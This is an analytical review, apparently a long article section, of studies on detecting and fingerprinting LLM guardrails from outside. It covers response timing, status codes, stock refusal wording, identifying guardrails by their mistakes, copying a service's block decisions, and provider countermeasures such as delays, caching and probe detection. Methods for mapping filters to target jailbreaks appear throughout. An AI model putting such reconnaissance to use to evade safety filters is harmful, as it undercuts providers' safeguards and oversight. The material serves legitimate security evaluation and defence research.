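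The researchers then check whether the replies to malicious prompts differ from the baseline by more than chance would explain. For signals that fall into categories, such as status codes, they use Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the replies at least as unevenly as observed.

Suppose all ten harmless prompts return code 200 and all ten jailbreaks return an error. If the code were unrelated to the type of prompt, a split this clean would occur only about once in 92,000 experiments. The probability would be about 3% if only five jailbreaks returned an error, and about 9% if only four did. A test that relies on return codes alone could therefore miss a guardrail that catches fewer than half of the jailbreaks.

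Response times need a different test because they can take any value. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of replies in each group that arrived by each possible cut-off time. Its result is the largest gap between the two shares. It can detect a change in spread as well as in the average, which is useful because a stock message may always take nearly the same time.

With ten replies in each group, the gap must reach 70 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. By the same measure, the gap between moderated and unmoderated answers in Lipphardt and colleagues' data is 32 points, which would need about 36 replies per group to be significant.

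A significant difference isn't enough to identify a block, so Hackett and Garraghan also consider its direction. More error codes or shorter response times may indicate a block, although an output filter that reads complete answers wouldn't shorten response times.

Comparing many signals also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. The differences Hackett and Garraghan found were significant at q < 0.001, where q is a p-value adjusted for the number of comparisons.

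Once the tester has detected a guardrail, the signals that accompany its blocks form a guardrail fingerprint, which might combine a particular status code, a header and a recurring sentence. The tester can compare any new refusal with this fingerprint to judge whether the guardrail or the model produced it.

### How well the combined signals worked

Hackett and Garraghan tested the method on nine guardrails, six blocking patterns and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). A blocking pattern is how a block appears from outside the service, for example as an error code or as an ordinary reply containing a stock apology. They tested all 162 combinations, plus controls without a guardrail.

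With 40 prompts per run, the method detected the guardrail in all 162 configurations and raised no false alarms on the controls. Using HTTP signals alone, it detected 67%, because some blocking patterns left no trace in the HTTP data. One would expect that rate if four of the six patterns changed the data, so it depends heavily on which patterns the researchers included. HTTP signals would do worse on services that mostly return stock text with a normal status code.

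The researchers also had a language model read the replies and judge whether a guardrail was present. Its accuracy was 86%, but it wrongly reported a guardrail in 33% of the unprotected controls.

The false-alarm rates may be based on very few cases. If there was one control for each model, the judge's 33% came from a single mistake, and zero false alarms out of three would be compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. The detection rate is based on more cases, although the 162 configurations were not independent because they reused the same nine guardrails and three models.

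Telling whether a guardrail or the model produced a single refusal is harder than detecting a guardrail, because the tester can't average over a set of prompts. On 100 new prompts, the fingerprints separated guardrail blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. Separation was perfect for five of the nine guardrails. If the 98% figure weights each guardrail equally, the other four averaged about 95.5%.

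The method also gave a rough picture of what each guardrail covered. The results broadly matched the vendors' descriptions, except that a classifier described as detecting prompt injection also responded weakly to jailbreaks. The two kinds of prompt overlap, so this may not be an error. With only ten prompts per category, the method could easily miss a category in which a guardrail acts only occasionally.

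### Why timing was only supporting evidence

HTTP signals and wording were the most reliable indicators. Timing helped but could produce false positives, because malicious prompts sometimes led an unprotected model to give a shorter answer, even though the researchers had tried to choose prompts it wouldn't refuse. Shorter answers could also explain the quick replies reported in MasterKey.

Measuring time per token as well as total time helps resolve some of the ambiguity. The table shows why, using Bard's approximate 2023 speeds (one second of fixed overhead plus 0.047 seconds per token) and an assumed half-second block.

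| Reply | Visible tokens | Total time | Time per visible token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 200 | 10.4 s | 0.05 s |
| Short model refusal | 10 | 1.5 s | 0.15 s |
| Input filter's stock message | 10 | 0.5 s | 0.05 s |
| Stock message after an output filter discards 200 tokens | 10 | 10.4 s | 1.04 s |

When an output filter discards a long answer, the delay is noticeable because ten visible tokens would not normally take ten seconds. However, a model that writes 190 tokens of hidden reasoning before a ten-token refusal would take just as long. The response times of a short refusal and an input filter's block differ by only about a second, which ordinary variation in server load could hide.

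A busy server can delay a response, but it doesn't change a repeated stock sentence or an unusual status code. Where such signals exist, timing adds little evidence about whether a guardrail acted. Timing is more useful when a provider has made blocks and refusals look alike, but the tester then has nothing else to check the timing against.

### What a constructed test bed can establish

Hackett and Garraghan set the blocking patterns themselves. Their study, unlike MasterKey, therefore tested systems with known defences, so they could count the method's mistakes. But the 100% detection rate applies only to six kinds of block that they had anticipated. Recovering all six expected fingerprints is good evidence that the method works when a guardrail blocks in a consistent and recognisable way.

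Commercial services may be less consistent than a test system. A provider might run several guardrails with different messages, vary the wording, or return a block in the format of an ordinary answer, as Redpanda's software can. Its server load will also vary more. The fingerprint works only until the provider changes these details, and the researchers recommend repeating the tests when a model, guardrail or application changes.

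The method also assumes access to an API. A chatbot's website shows users less, but their browsers still receive status codes and sometimes much more, as Villa and colleagues found when they recorded ChatGPT's traffic.

Mindgard and Lancaster University both contributed to the research, and Mindgard sells the kind of security testing it recommends, so it benefits if customers conclude that they need this sort of reconnaissance. That isn't a reason to reject the results, but an independent test on deployed services whose operators could confirm the answers would be much stronger evidence than testing more configurations of the same test bed.

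### Identifying the guardrail

Detecting a guardrail doesn't reveal which one it is. Two guardrails may take the same time and return the same message, but they won't make exactly the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues used this in AP-Test (Findings of ACL 2026), which identifies a guardrail using prompts that only that guardrail wrongly labels unsafe.

AP-Test doesn't search through every possible guardrail. The tester names a candidate, and the method returns a match score between 0 and 1. If r is the share of test prompts that the service refuses and c is the share that the candidate refuses when queried directly, the score used in the experiments was:

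match score = (min(r, c) ÷ c)²

A score above 0.5 counts as a match, so the service must refuse at least about 71% as often as the candidate does (the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71).

The researchers tried four candidate guardrails, WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard, all open models that anyone can download and study. For each of the language models Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, they built 11 services, ten with different guardrails and one with none. AP-Test classified every service correctly, whether the guardrail checked prompts or answers. It also made no mistakes on 36 services that covered every combination of input and output guardrails, with one of five guardrails or none at each position.

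Perfect accuracy is less impressive here than it sounds because only one of the 11 services used WildGuard. A method that always answered "no" would have been right about that candidate 91% of the time. The scores are more convincing because, in the input tests on Llama 3.1, the service with WildGuard scored 1.00 and no other scored above 0.05.

Related guardrails were harder to tell apart. Two Aegis models, which another team built by further training Llama Guard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 as matches for Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues counted these as correct because they wanted to recognise modified versions too. But when they tested for Llama Guard 2 at the output, a service with Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44, not far below the threshold.

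Another weakness of the formula is that it gives a perfect score to any service that refuses at least as often as the candidate, so a filter that rejected all unusual-looking text could match every candidate. A tester who tried several candidates would probably notice this, but one who tried only the expected guardrail might not.

AP-Test can identify a guardrail by name, which measuring delay alone cannot do, but it needs a candidate guardrail that the tester can run. Yang and colleagues did not test rule-based filters or proprietary guardrails, so their results don't cover the private systems that large chatbot companies may use. They argue that many developers will adapt an open guardrail rather than build their own, and cite 335,571 downloads of Llama Guard 3 in March 2025, though that figure doesn't measure how many services deploy it.

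The owner of a guardrail could also use such a test legitimately, to check whether another company was running the guardrail without permission.

### Copying the decisions

An attacker may not need to know which guardrail a service uses if they can predict what it will block. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (GRA), from November 2025, describes an attempt to train a model that copies a service's safety decisions. The attack targeted ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and the API queries cost less than $85.

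The copies distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.89. They rarely flagged harmless prompts but missed between 15% and 27% of malicious ones. These scores show that the copies had become reasonable classifiers, but not how closely each one agreed with its original, because two good classifiers can agree on easy cases without one being a copy of the other.

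The headline result, a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, is even less direct evidence about blocking, because it comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. A copy could give the same answers about ethics as ChatGPT and still make different decisions about borderline prompts.

A more direct comparison gives mixed results. The researchers scored the toxicity of each system's responses, where lower is safer. On jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard's scores were 0.025 for ChatGPT and 0.201 for its copy, about eight times as high. On prompt injections the scores were much closer, at 0.164 and 0.219. The copy clearly wasn't a faithful replica, though it did better than copies made by earlier methods on both kinds of prompt.

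The GRA researchers observed only the final responses of commercial chatbots, which combine the model's own refusals with any guardrail's blocks. They did not separate the two, and their definition of a guardrail includes safety training built into the model. GRA is therefore better described as producing a partial copy of the whole service's behaviour.

Even so, an accurate enough copy could predict the verdict on a prompt before the attacker sends it to the service. Response times can suggest at what stage a request failed, but only after it has been sent. Training a copy takes thousands of examples, compared with 40 prompts for Hackett and Garraghan's method.

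### How much of the refusing a guardrail does

A tester might detect a guardrail, name it correctly and still not know how much it contributes. Zhang and colleagues, whose August 2026 experiments compared guardrails in front of the same model, also measured the guardrail's share of all refusals:

guardrail's share = guardrail blocks ÷ (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

The researchers counted a reply as a guardrail block if it exactly matched the guardrail's stock message, and used a language model to identify refusals among the other replies. The two counts can't overlap in the systems they tested, because a blocked prompt never reaches the model.

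The experiment used one guardrail, WildGuard, in front of two open models, with 100 prompts in each condition. The conditions differed in what the guardrail received.

| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in a format it couldn't read | 0 | All | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
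| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create either of the first two conditions. The 99% result could occur only in a laboratory, because a real guardrail doesn't receive an undisguised copy of the attacker's request. But evaluators could easily supply one by mistake, since test datasets often store the plain and disguised versions side by side. Zhang and colleagues found this risk in the published code of other projects, but found no published result that it had inflated.

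The result was 0% because the guardrail received nothing it could judge, not because it judged the requests badly. When the researchers sent 100 harmful and 200 harmless requests in the unreadable format, it blocked none of them. It had blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were in ordinary text.

The guardrail's share of refusals also differs from the share of harm it prevents, because the model would refuse some of the blocked prompts without it. Zhang and colleagues measured this by running the models without the guardrail. With disguised requests, adding the guardrail reduced the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points. When the guardrail was given the plain requests, it reduced the rate by 38 to 59 points, three to six times as much in the matched comparisons.

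Hackett and Garraghan's method looks for differences that a block causes. If the guardrail can't read the test prompts in the form they arrive in, it blocks nothing, and the service looks unprotected. An outside tester can therefore conclude from a negative result only that no guardrail reacted detectably to those prompts.

Zhang and colleagues point out that people who publish evaluations could usually calculate this share from data they already have, but report only the combined refusal rate. The calculation works only for guardrails that replace the reply. It can't separate the defence's effect from the model's own refusals when the defence rewrites the prompt and leaves the model to answer.

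### Do the defences form a sequence?

Some researchers try to infer which defence is failing from the kinds of attack that succeed. In February 2026, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju proposed four checkpoints: a check on the prompt's wording, a check on its intent, and the same two checks on the answer. They altered 81 harmful requests using 13 techniques, each of which they had assigned to the checkpoint it was supposed to evade.

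The table gives their severity-weighted success rates.

| Checkpoint the prompts were meant to evade | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (direct request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Input wording | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Input intent | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Output wording | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Output intent | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju concluded that checks on input wording were the strongest defences and output defences the weakest. The differences in success between kinds of prompt are large and could help a provider decide which kinds to work on, but it is much less certain that particular checkpoints explain them.

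In a sequential pipeline, a prompt must pass every checkpoint. If a prompt always evaded the check on input wording, but each of the other three checkpoints let through half of what it received, the attack would succeed 12.5% of the time, close to the 13% average the researchers measured for this group. The low rate therefore doesn't show whether the check on input wording is strong or useless.

The high success rates for output attacks are also ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that those prompts included the framing meant to get past the check on input intent, so the results combine both effects. The prompts aimed only at input intent are more informative about output filtering. The researchers say these prompts produce answers that are still recognisably harmful, yet their weighted success rates were 45% to 72%. Either these services had no output filter, or their filters missed many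 of those answers.

Some of the replies suggest that the checkpoints weren't separate. When the researchers disguised the wording of a request, Claude sometimes commented on the disguise before refusing, which a keyword filter with a stock message couldn't have done. The model had evidently read the prompt and recognised its purpose, so a refusal that the framework attributes to a check on wording came from the model's judgement of intent.

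Two of the disguises also did worse than direct requests on all three models, by 0.4 to 6.6 percentage points. If they had only evaded a keyword check, they should have done at least as well. The differences were small, but they fit the explanation that the disguise itself made the model more likely to refuse.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju call their pipeline a useful abstraction, not a claim about internal architecture, and recognise that safety training affects a model's behaviour throughout. But they also cite MasterKey, by Deng and colleagues, as evidence that commercial chatbots filter both input and output. Deng and colleagues concluded that Bard and Bing Chat do not filter input, and they did not infer ChatGPT's filters, which Dhahbi and Thimmaraju include in their account.

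A better test of the sequence would identify the source of each refusal before assigning it to a checkpoint. Some APIs return an error code or a stop reason when a guardrail acts, and Hackett and Garraghan's fingerprints could help with those that don't. If prompts meant to evade an input filter reduced that filter's blocks but left the model's refusals unchanged, that would be good evidence for separate checkpoints.

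## Hiding the timing signal and detecting probes

Providers can make response times less informative, or they can look for the repeated requests that a timing analysis needs. The MasterKey paper, by Deng and colleagues, recommends neither. It advises providers to strengthen models' safety training, check prompts as well as answers, analyse context to catch disguised text, and automate stress tests.

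The researchers acknowledged that their timing test would fail on a service that kept writing after it detected a forbidden prompt. Later proposals aim to disguise refusals similarly without generating the unwanted answer.

### Why random delay is weak

The obvious countermeasure is to add a random delay to each rejection. Suppose one filter rejects prompts after 0.2 seconds and another after 1.2 seconds, and the service adds a uniformly random delay of 0 to 5 seconds. Response times then range from 0.2 to 5.2 seconds for the first filter and from 1.2 to 6.2 seconds for the second, so a single reply usually reveals little about which filter rejected the prompt.

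A tester who collects 50 replies from each filter can still tell them apart. The added delay has a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √12, or about 1.44 seconds, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

1.44 × √(2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.29 seconds

Both filters receive the same average delay, so the true difference is still one second. That gives a z-score of about 3.5, which chance alone would produce about once in 2,000 experiments.

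The fastest replies can show sooner which filter is responsible. The slower filter never replies in under 1.2 seconds, while the faster one does 20% of the time. If the faster filter is responsible, a tester who sends 14 requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one reply under 1.2 seconds. Villa and colleagues, who mapped DALL·E's filters, reject random delay as a defence, partly because later filters would still have longer minimum times.

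Longer delays add protection only gradually. With delays of up to 30 seconds, the tester would need 89 requests instead of 14, but users whose requests are rejected would wait an extra 15 seconds on average.

### Making a rejection take as long as a success

Villa and colleagues propose a different kind of delay. When a filter rejects a prompt, the service draws a time at random from the distribution of successful response times and holds the rejection until that much time has passed. An early rejection would then take about as long as producing an image.

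To see whether this was feasible, they fitted standard probability distributions to the successful response times. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to measure the largest gap between each fitted curve and the data.

| System | Best-fitting distribution | Largest gap | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL·E 2 | Log-normal | 6.3 percentage points | 0.894 |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | Gamma | 4.5 points | 0.190 |
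| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | Gamma | 6.3 points | 0.108 |

Both distributions allow for occasional long delays. A gamma distribution can also represent the total time of several random stages, which suits DALL·E 3 because it rewrites the prompt before generating an image.

Villa and colleagues conclude that delayed rejections would be statistically indistinguishable from successes, because none of the p-values is low enough to reject the fit. The p-values don't establish this, since a small sample can hide a poor fit. DALL·E 2 has by far the highest p-value although its gap is as large as any, and these two figures imply a sample of only about 80 responses. The researchers also chose the best of several distributions after fitting them to the same data, which makes the standard test too lenient.

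A small gap would be hard to exploit. If the true gap for ChatGPT were 6.3 points, an attacker would need about 940 successes and 940 delayed rejections to detect it.

Late rejections are a bigger problem. If the image filter rejects a picture after 13 seconds but the service has drawn a time of 10 seconds, the user receives the rejection after the longer of the two. Suppose late rejections would normally take about as long as successes. With the added rule, their times would follow the longer of two draws from the distribution, while early rejections would follow a single draw. The share of rejections received by a given time would then differ between the two kinds by up to 25 percentage points, and about 60 replies of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. The provider can avoid this by delaying only the early rejections.

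The right distribution also depends on the prompt and the server load. If the service draws from the times of all successful prompts, the times for repeated rejections of one prompt may vary more than those for repeated successes of a similar prompt. Villa and colleagues tested how well their curves fit, but not whether an attacker could recognise rejections delayed this way.

Delaying refusals to hide the timing signal would make users wait longer. DALL·E 2's blocklist rejected words within 0.25 seconds, and matching the time taken by a successful generation would have raised this to roughly ten seconds or more. Someone whose harmless prompt had set off a filter would wait that long to learn that they needed to reword it. The wait could be much longer on OpenAI's current image models, which can take two minutes to process complex prompts.

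The difference can be just as large for text. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports response times for a security tool that uses NeMo Guardrails, software that adds checks to a language model. A blocked input took about 0.5 seconds. A request that passed every check took 10 to 15 seconds, because the input check, the answer and the output check each needed a separate call to a language model. Delaying blocked responses to match would make them take 20 to 30 times as long.

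### What a streamed answer reveals

An image usually arrives all at once, so the service has to disguise only the total response time. With streamed text, the user can see when the first token arrives, how quickly the rest follow and where the answer stops. If a chatbot normally starts writing after one second, a ten-second silence followed by a refusal would look suspicious.

When a prompt is blocked, it would be better to match the timing of the model's own short refusals than that of its full answers. The user can already see that the service has refused, so the provider only needs to hide which component refused. The service could start the stock message when the model would normally start writing, and send it at the model's usual pace. The user would then wait perhaps a second longer, instead of the ten seconds that matching a full answer might add.

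Hiding the timing signal doesn't help when streaming moderation stops an answer midway, because the user can read the last words before the break and doesn't need to time anything.

Some countermeasures for streamed text address a different attacker, who watches encrypted network traffic and tries to identify the topic of a conversation. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested 28 models and found that packet sizes and timing often revealed the topic. Adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting extra packets each reduced the leak, but none removed it. Padding would not affect a MasterKey-style test, because the tester can read the reply and measure its length directly. Batching would make the tester's measurements of the pace and stopping point less precise.

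### Buffering the whole answer

A service can hide both the pace and the stopping point by buffering, or holding the whole answer until the output filter has read it. At Bard's 2023 speed, the first word of a 200-token answer would then appear after about ten seconds instead of one. But buffering alone doesn't hide the total time, so a late one-sentence refusal would still point to an output filter.

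One would expect a filter that reads the complete answer to make better decisions. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared small Qwen3Guard guardrails that read different amounts of text, and also tested FreoStream, their own improved streaming guardrail. The table gives average results on four known jailbreak methods and four sets of sensitive but harmless requests.

| What the guardrail reads | Jailbreak success, GPT-4o | Harmless requests refused, GPT-4o | Jailbreak success, DeepSeek-R1 | Harmless requests refused, DeepSeek-R1 |
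| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 55.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% | 22.1% |
| Prompt and complete answer | 30.3% | 17.1% | 16.3% | 15.7% |
| Each token during generation | 17.2% | 28.4% | 8.6% | 19.4% |
| Each token, with FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |

The basic streaming guardrail stopped more jailbreaks than the one that checked complete answers, but it also refused more harmless requests, so it may simply have been stricter. A streaming filter can also misclassify a word before the context arrives, for example by stopping an answer about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose".

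FreoStream reduces such mistakes with a second check. When the streaming guardrail flags a token, another model predicts the rest of the answer and judges the full text. The service stops the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. Without the second check, refusals of harmless requests on GPT-4o rose from 7.2% to 28.7%. The two checks run in parallel, and the total time was close to that of the basic streaming guardrail. On these tests, at least, a provider would not have gained accuracy by buffering.

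The second check might also make timing analysis harder, although Wang and colleagues did not design it for that. The model keeps writing while the check runs, so the answer would stop some distance after the word that triggered it. MasterKey's keyword test relied on the answer ending close to that word.

### Mirage and cached prompts

*Mirage* (2026), by Yan and Zhang of Nanyang Technological University (Zhang also co-wrote MasterKey), is the most thorough test of using delay to hide a timing signal, but it deals with a different leak. It tries to hide whether a server has reused cached work. A prompt that matches cached text gets its first token sooner, so an attacker can guess how another user's private prompt continues and look for the guess that gets the quickest reply.

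Mirage counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. The first passes without delay, but a second in quick succession triggers the defence. Mirage then holds back the first token until the wait is nearly as long as it would currently be for the slowest uncached requests, based on the 97th percentile of recent requests. It delays every later token by the same amount, because otherwise the tokens generated during the wait would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. The delay happens in the software that passes the reply to the user, so the GPU keeps working at full speed.

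On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one attack recovered the hidden token 92.4% of the time without a defence and 0.2% with Mirage. On Llama-3-8B, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds to produce its first token, and requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds. Delaying every sensitive request would have made everyone wait almost as long, at 417 milliseconds.

Yan and Zhang also tried drawing each delay from the distribution they wanted to imitate, much as Villa and colleagues propose for rejected images. They trained a classifier to tell disguised replies from genuinely slow ones and scored it on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy.

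| How Mirage chose the delay | Classifier's score | Average added delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn from the whole distribution | 0.67 | 10 ms |
| Held to the slow end of the distribution | 0.53 | 35 ms |

Drawing response times from the whole distribution left a usable signal because the uncached requests in the attack were slower than typical recent ones. The same could happen with an image generator if forbidden prompts differed from successful ones in length or complexity. Delaying every reply to the slow end of the distribution worked better and added only 35 milliseconds here. It would add far more delay on an image generator, where early and late rejections are many seconds apart.

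The disguise was not perfect even for cached prompts. On the DeepSeek model, a classifier that used the gaps between tokens scored 0.63.

Mirage would not have stopped MasterKey. Yan and Zhang explicitly exclude leaks through the number of tokens, which is the signal MasterKey measured. Mirage delays the whole answer without changing its length, so a ten-token refusal still finishes well before a 200-token answer.

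### Removing other clues

Some countermeasures make measurements harder to repeat or remove information that would help a tester interpret them.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cache of rejected prompts | Repeated timings of the same rejection | The first timing of each prompt, and a sudden speed-up afterwards |
| Identical wording, status codes and headers for all refusals | Labels that identify a guardrail's block | Response times and the choice of prompts refused |
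| No internal data sent to the user's browser | Separate timings for each stage, and internal error messages | The total response time |
| The same guardrails on old and new models | Differences between services | Whatever a tester can learn from one service |

Villa and colleagues suggest caching each rejected prompt for a limited time and checking the cache before running any other filter. A tester would then get only one original timing per prompt, and the service would save computing power. But if the cache stored guardrail blocks and not model refusals, a tester could infer that a guardrail had probably blocked any prompt that was refused much faster the second time. The provider could prevent this by delaying cached rejections too.

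A rejection cache also makes mistaken rejections last longer. DALL·E 3's verdicts on the same prompt varied, so a user whose harmless prompt was rejected could often succeed by trying again. With a cache, one rejection would block that prompt until the entry expired.

Refusals are difficult to make identical when the model writes some of them, because a stock sentence stands out among refusals that vary with the request. Even if the two kinds were indistinguishable, an attacker could still use the method of Yang and colleagues, who identified guardrails by which prompts each one blocked. Uniform messages also leave honest users and developers without an explanation.

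Withholding internal data is easier to justify because users rarely need it. Doing so would have prevented the ChatGPT leak that let Villa and colleagues time prompt rewriting and image generation separately. They also recommend deleting the rewritten prompt from the chatbot's working record once the image model has used it, so that a user can't get the chatbot to repeat it. The service could restore the text if the user asked for a variation on the picture.

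### Detecting the probes

An ordinary filter judges each request separately, while a stateful defence also keeps a record of earlier requests. Villa and colleagues suggest that such a defence could look for signs of an automated attack, such as consecutive requests that are unusually similar and results that alternate between rejection and success.

MasterKey's tests would probably have been conspicuous, since they repeated the same few prompts many times at four different lengths. Random delay is more useful when the provider also looks for this kind of repetition. A tester can still find the timing difference between two filters, but needs more requests to do it, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice.

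*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) argues that attackers can still refine a jailbreak over many attempts when the defence relies on grouping similar requests.

Rate limits and the risk of account suspension kept Deng and colleagues to 400 combinations of prompt and question on Ernie, compared with 17,000 on each of the other chatbots. They still found prompts that worked, and someone willing to keep opening new accounts could have sent many more combinations.

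OpenAI's automated checks delayed Villa and colleagues even less. The checks classified the researchers' first recording setup as a bot and cut off its live data, so they switched to passively recording their own browser's traffic and continued.

### False alarms and privacy

Many legitimate users behave like probers. People reword a request after a refusal, artists try dozens of versions of one image prompt, and developers run the same tests repeatedly. Because probing is rare, even an accurate detector could mostly flag innocent people. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a prober, a detector that flags 90% of probers and 1% of everyone else would flag about 110 innocent accounts for each prober it caught.

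Mirage's false alarm rate depended heavily on how it counted requests. When all users shared a single limit, a series of different but harmless requests after the same sensitive opening looked like an attack, and Mirage delayed 93% of them. Giving each authenticated user a separate limit reduced this to 0%, though only in a simulation. False alarms also caused little delay, with the first token arriving after 87 milliseconds instead of 25. A provider that suspends accounts needs much stronger evidence than one that briefly delays a reply.

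The warning signs also depend on the attack. Yan and Zhang built a version of Mirage for semantic caches, which match questions by meaning. There, harmless users tended to rephrase one question, while attackers asked about many different subjects. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, the harmless rephrasings averaged 0.835 and the attackers' questions 0.445. A detector that treated similar requests as suspicious would have flagged the harmless users instead of the attackers.

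Separate limits for each user are weaker against attackers with several accounts, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could rotate accounts or internet addresses. Timing measurements are easy to split across accounts. The 100 or so requests needed to distinguish 150-token from 200-token replies on Bing Chat could come from 20 accounts sending five each. Mirage counts all anonymous users together, so opening new anonymous connections does not help an attacker. But an attacker with 50 authenticated accounts would get at least 50 guesses without a delay.

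To connect those accounts, a provider would have to store prompts, or fingerprints of them, and compare them across users. Villa and colleagues cite earlier research showing that detectors that keep such records can leak information between users. For example, if a service blocked any prompt that closely matched a recent one, a stranger could submit a guess and learn from the block that somebody else had sent something similar.

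Attackers can also slow down. Mirage gives past requests less weight over time, and it returns to normal about 138 seconds after two quick guesses if no more follow. Yan and Zhang argue that an attack on a cache usually fails if the attacker waits, because the server will probably have deleted the cached text by then. A guardrail stays in place between requests, so someone timing it can wait. At one request every 138 seconds, the Bing Chat comparison would take less than four hours from a single account. A provider could catch slower probes by tracking requests for longer, but would then have to keep more of every user's history.

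## What attackers and providers gain from defence inference

An attacker who knows which defence stopped a prompt can avoid wasting attempts on prompts designed for a different one. Suppose the attacker has two collections of jailbreaks, one aimed at the model's safety training and the other at an output filter. Each prompt has a 2% chance of working if it suits the defence, and no chance otherwise. Alternating between the collections takes about 100 attempts per success on average, and knowing which to use cuts this to 50.

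Saving those 50 attempts may not justify the effort, since a single timing comparison could take more than 100 requests. If only one suitable prompt in 500 worked, the attacker would save about 500 attempts, which is clearly worth the effort. The attacker can also reuse the result until the provider changes its defences. But knowing which defence is active matters less to an attacker who can prepare for all of them with a method like UniAttack.

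A provider knows its own design and can log which component stopped each request, so it does not need to infer its defences from delays. It mainly lacks an outsider's view, which a black-box test can supply by showing how much an attacker could learn from its refusals and whether each layer still works in the deployed service.

Defences that work separately can fail in combination. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that applied four defences to an AI agent's memory. Wrapping the defences around one another left the component that ranks memories unable to reach the memory store, and it failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, but a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

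Customers and auditors have more to gain from defence inference than providers do, because they can't see the providers' logs. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), prompt injection attacks on applications that combine several AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on Qwen and 77% on Llama, compared with 33% on GPT-5 behind Microsoft Azure's filter. The comparison doesn't separate the filter's effect from GPT-5's own resistance. A company building on GPT-5 would need to know how much each contributes before moving its application to a host without that filter.

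### MasterKey's advice and disclosure

Deng and colleagues made four recommendations to providers, but only the advice to check prompts and analyse context draws on their timing results.

The researchers recommended input checks because they concluded that Bard and Bing Chat had none. Microsoft had described classifiers that checked Bing Chat's prompts, so the researchers may have been advising it to add checks it already had. The advice could still help a service that checks only its answers.

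The researchers recommended analysing context because attackers can disguise text to get past a keyword filter. This recommendation relies partly on the keyword test, whose interpretation is uncertain. The success of their hand-written prompt gave them another reason, although that prompt may have worked by confusing the model rather than a filter.

The recommendation to strengthen safety training came from the jailbreak results. If the quick refusals in the timing tests came from the models themselves, the training behind Bard and Bing Chat was already better than the researchers assumed. Automated stress testing would have been good advice regardless of the timing results, and MasterKey showed that a trained model could write test prompts in bulk.

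Deng and colleagues say that they promptly reported their successful jailbreaks to the providers and were working with them on testing and possible defences. They also withheld their full set of jailbreaks until the providers had dealt with the problems. The paper quotes no reply from a provider and describes no resulting change, so there is no good basis for crediting it with later improvements to Bard or Bing Chat.

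OpenAI's response to the leak in ChatGPT's image interface is better documented. OpenAI promptly acknowledged the report from Villa and colleagues, who also sent it their paper before publication. The researchers' disclosure statement doesn't mention a fix.

### Does checking both prompts and answers help?

Most jailbreak studies test a model without its filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included them, testing ten attacks, seven models and six filters. It used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Five of the filters checked both prompts and answers, while the sixth, GradSafe, checked only prompts.

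The table shows how the filters handled TAP, an automated attack that succeeded 98% of the time against the open model Mistral-7B with no filter. It also shows how the filters classified ordinary requests without a jailbreak.

| Filter | TAP attempts that passed | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Time per sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 28% | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
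| Llama Guard | 8% | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 47% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | 11% | 97% | 12% | 40.67 s |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 1% | 99% | 14% | 7.22 s |

(The paper's text gives these times in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, which is far more plausible for o3.)

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak they tested. Including PromptGuard almost guarantees this result, because it also flagged every harmless request. The conclusion still holds without PromptGuard, since o3 let through at most 9% of attempts for any combination of attack and model. But o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless requests, and an outsider could easily measure its seven-second delay.

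These results support MasterKey's advice to add input checks. If Llama Guard had checked only answers, 31% of the TAP attempts would have passed, and checking prompts as well would have reduced this to 8%. For OpenAI's tool, the figure would have fallen from 66% to 28%. Adding answer checks to prompt checks helped much less. With OpenAI's tool, it would have stopped only one more attempt in 100.

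### Combining different defences

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared combinations of up to six defences. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, selected five representative attacks, and recommended three combinations for different priorities.

| Combination | Average reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Change in response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
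| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | -9.2% | +2.16 s |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | -7.8% | +0.48 s |
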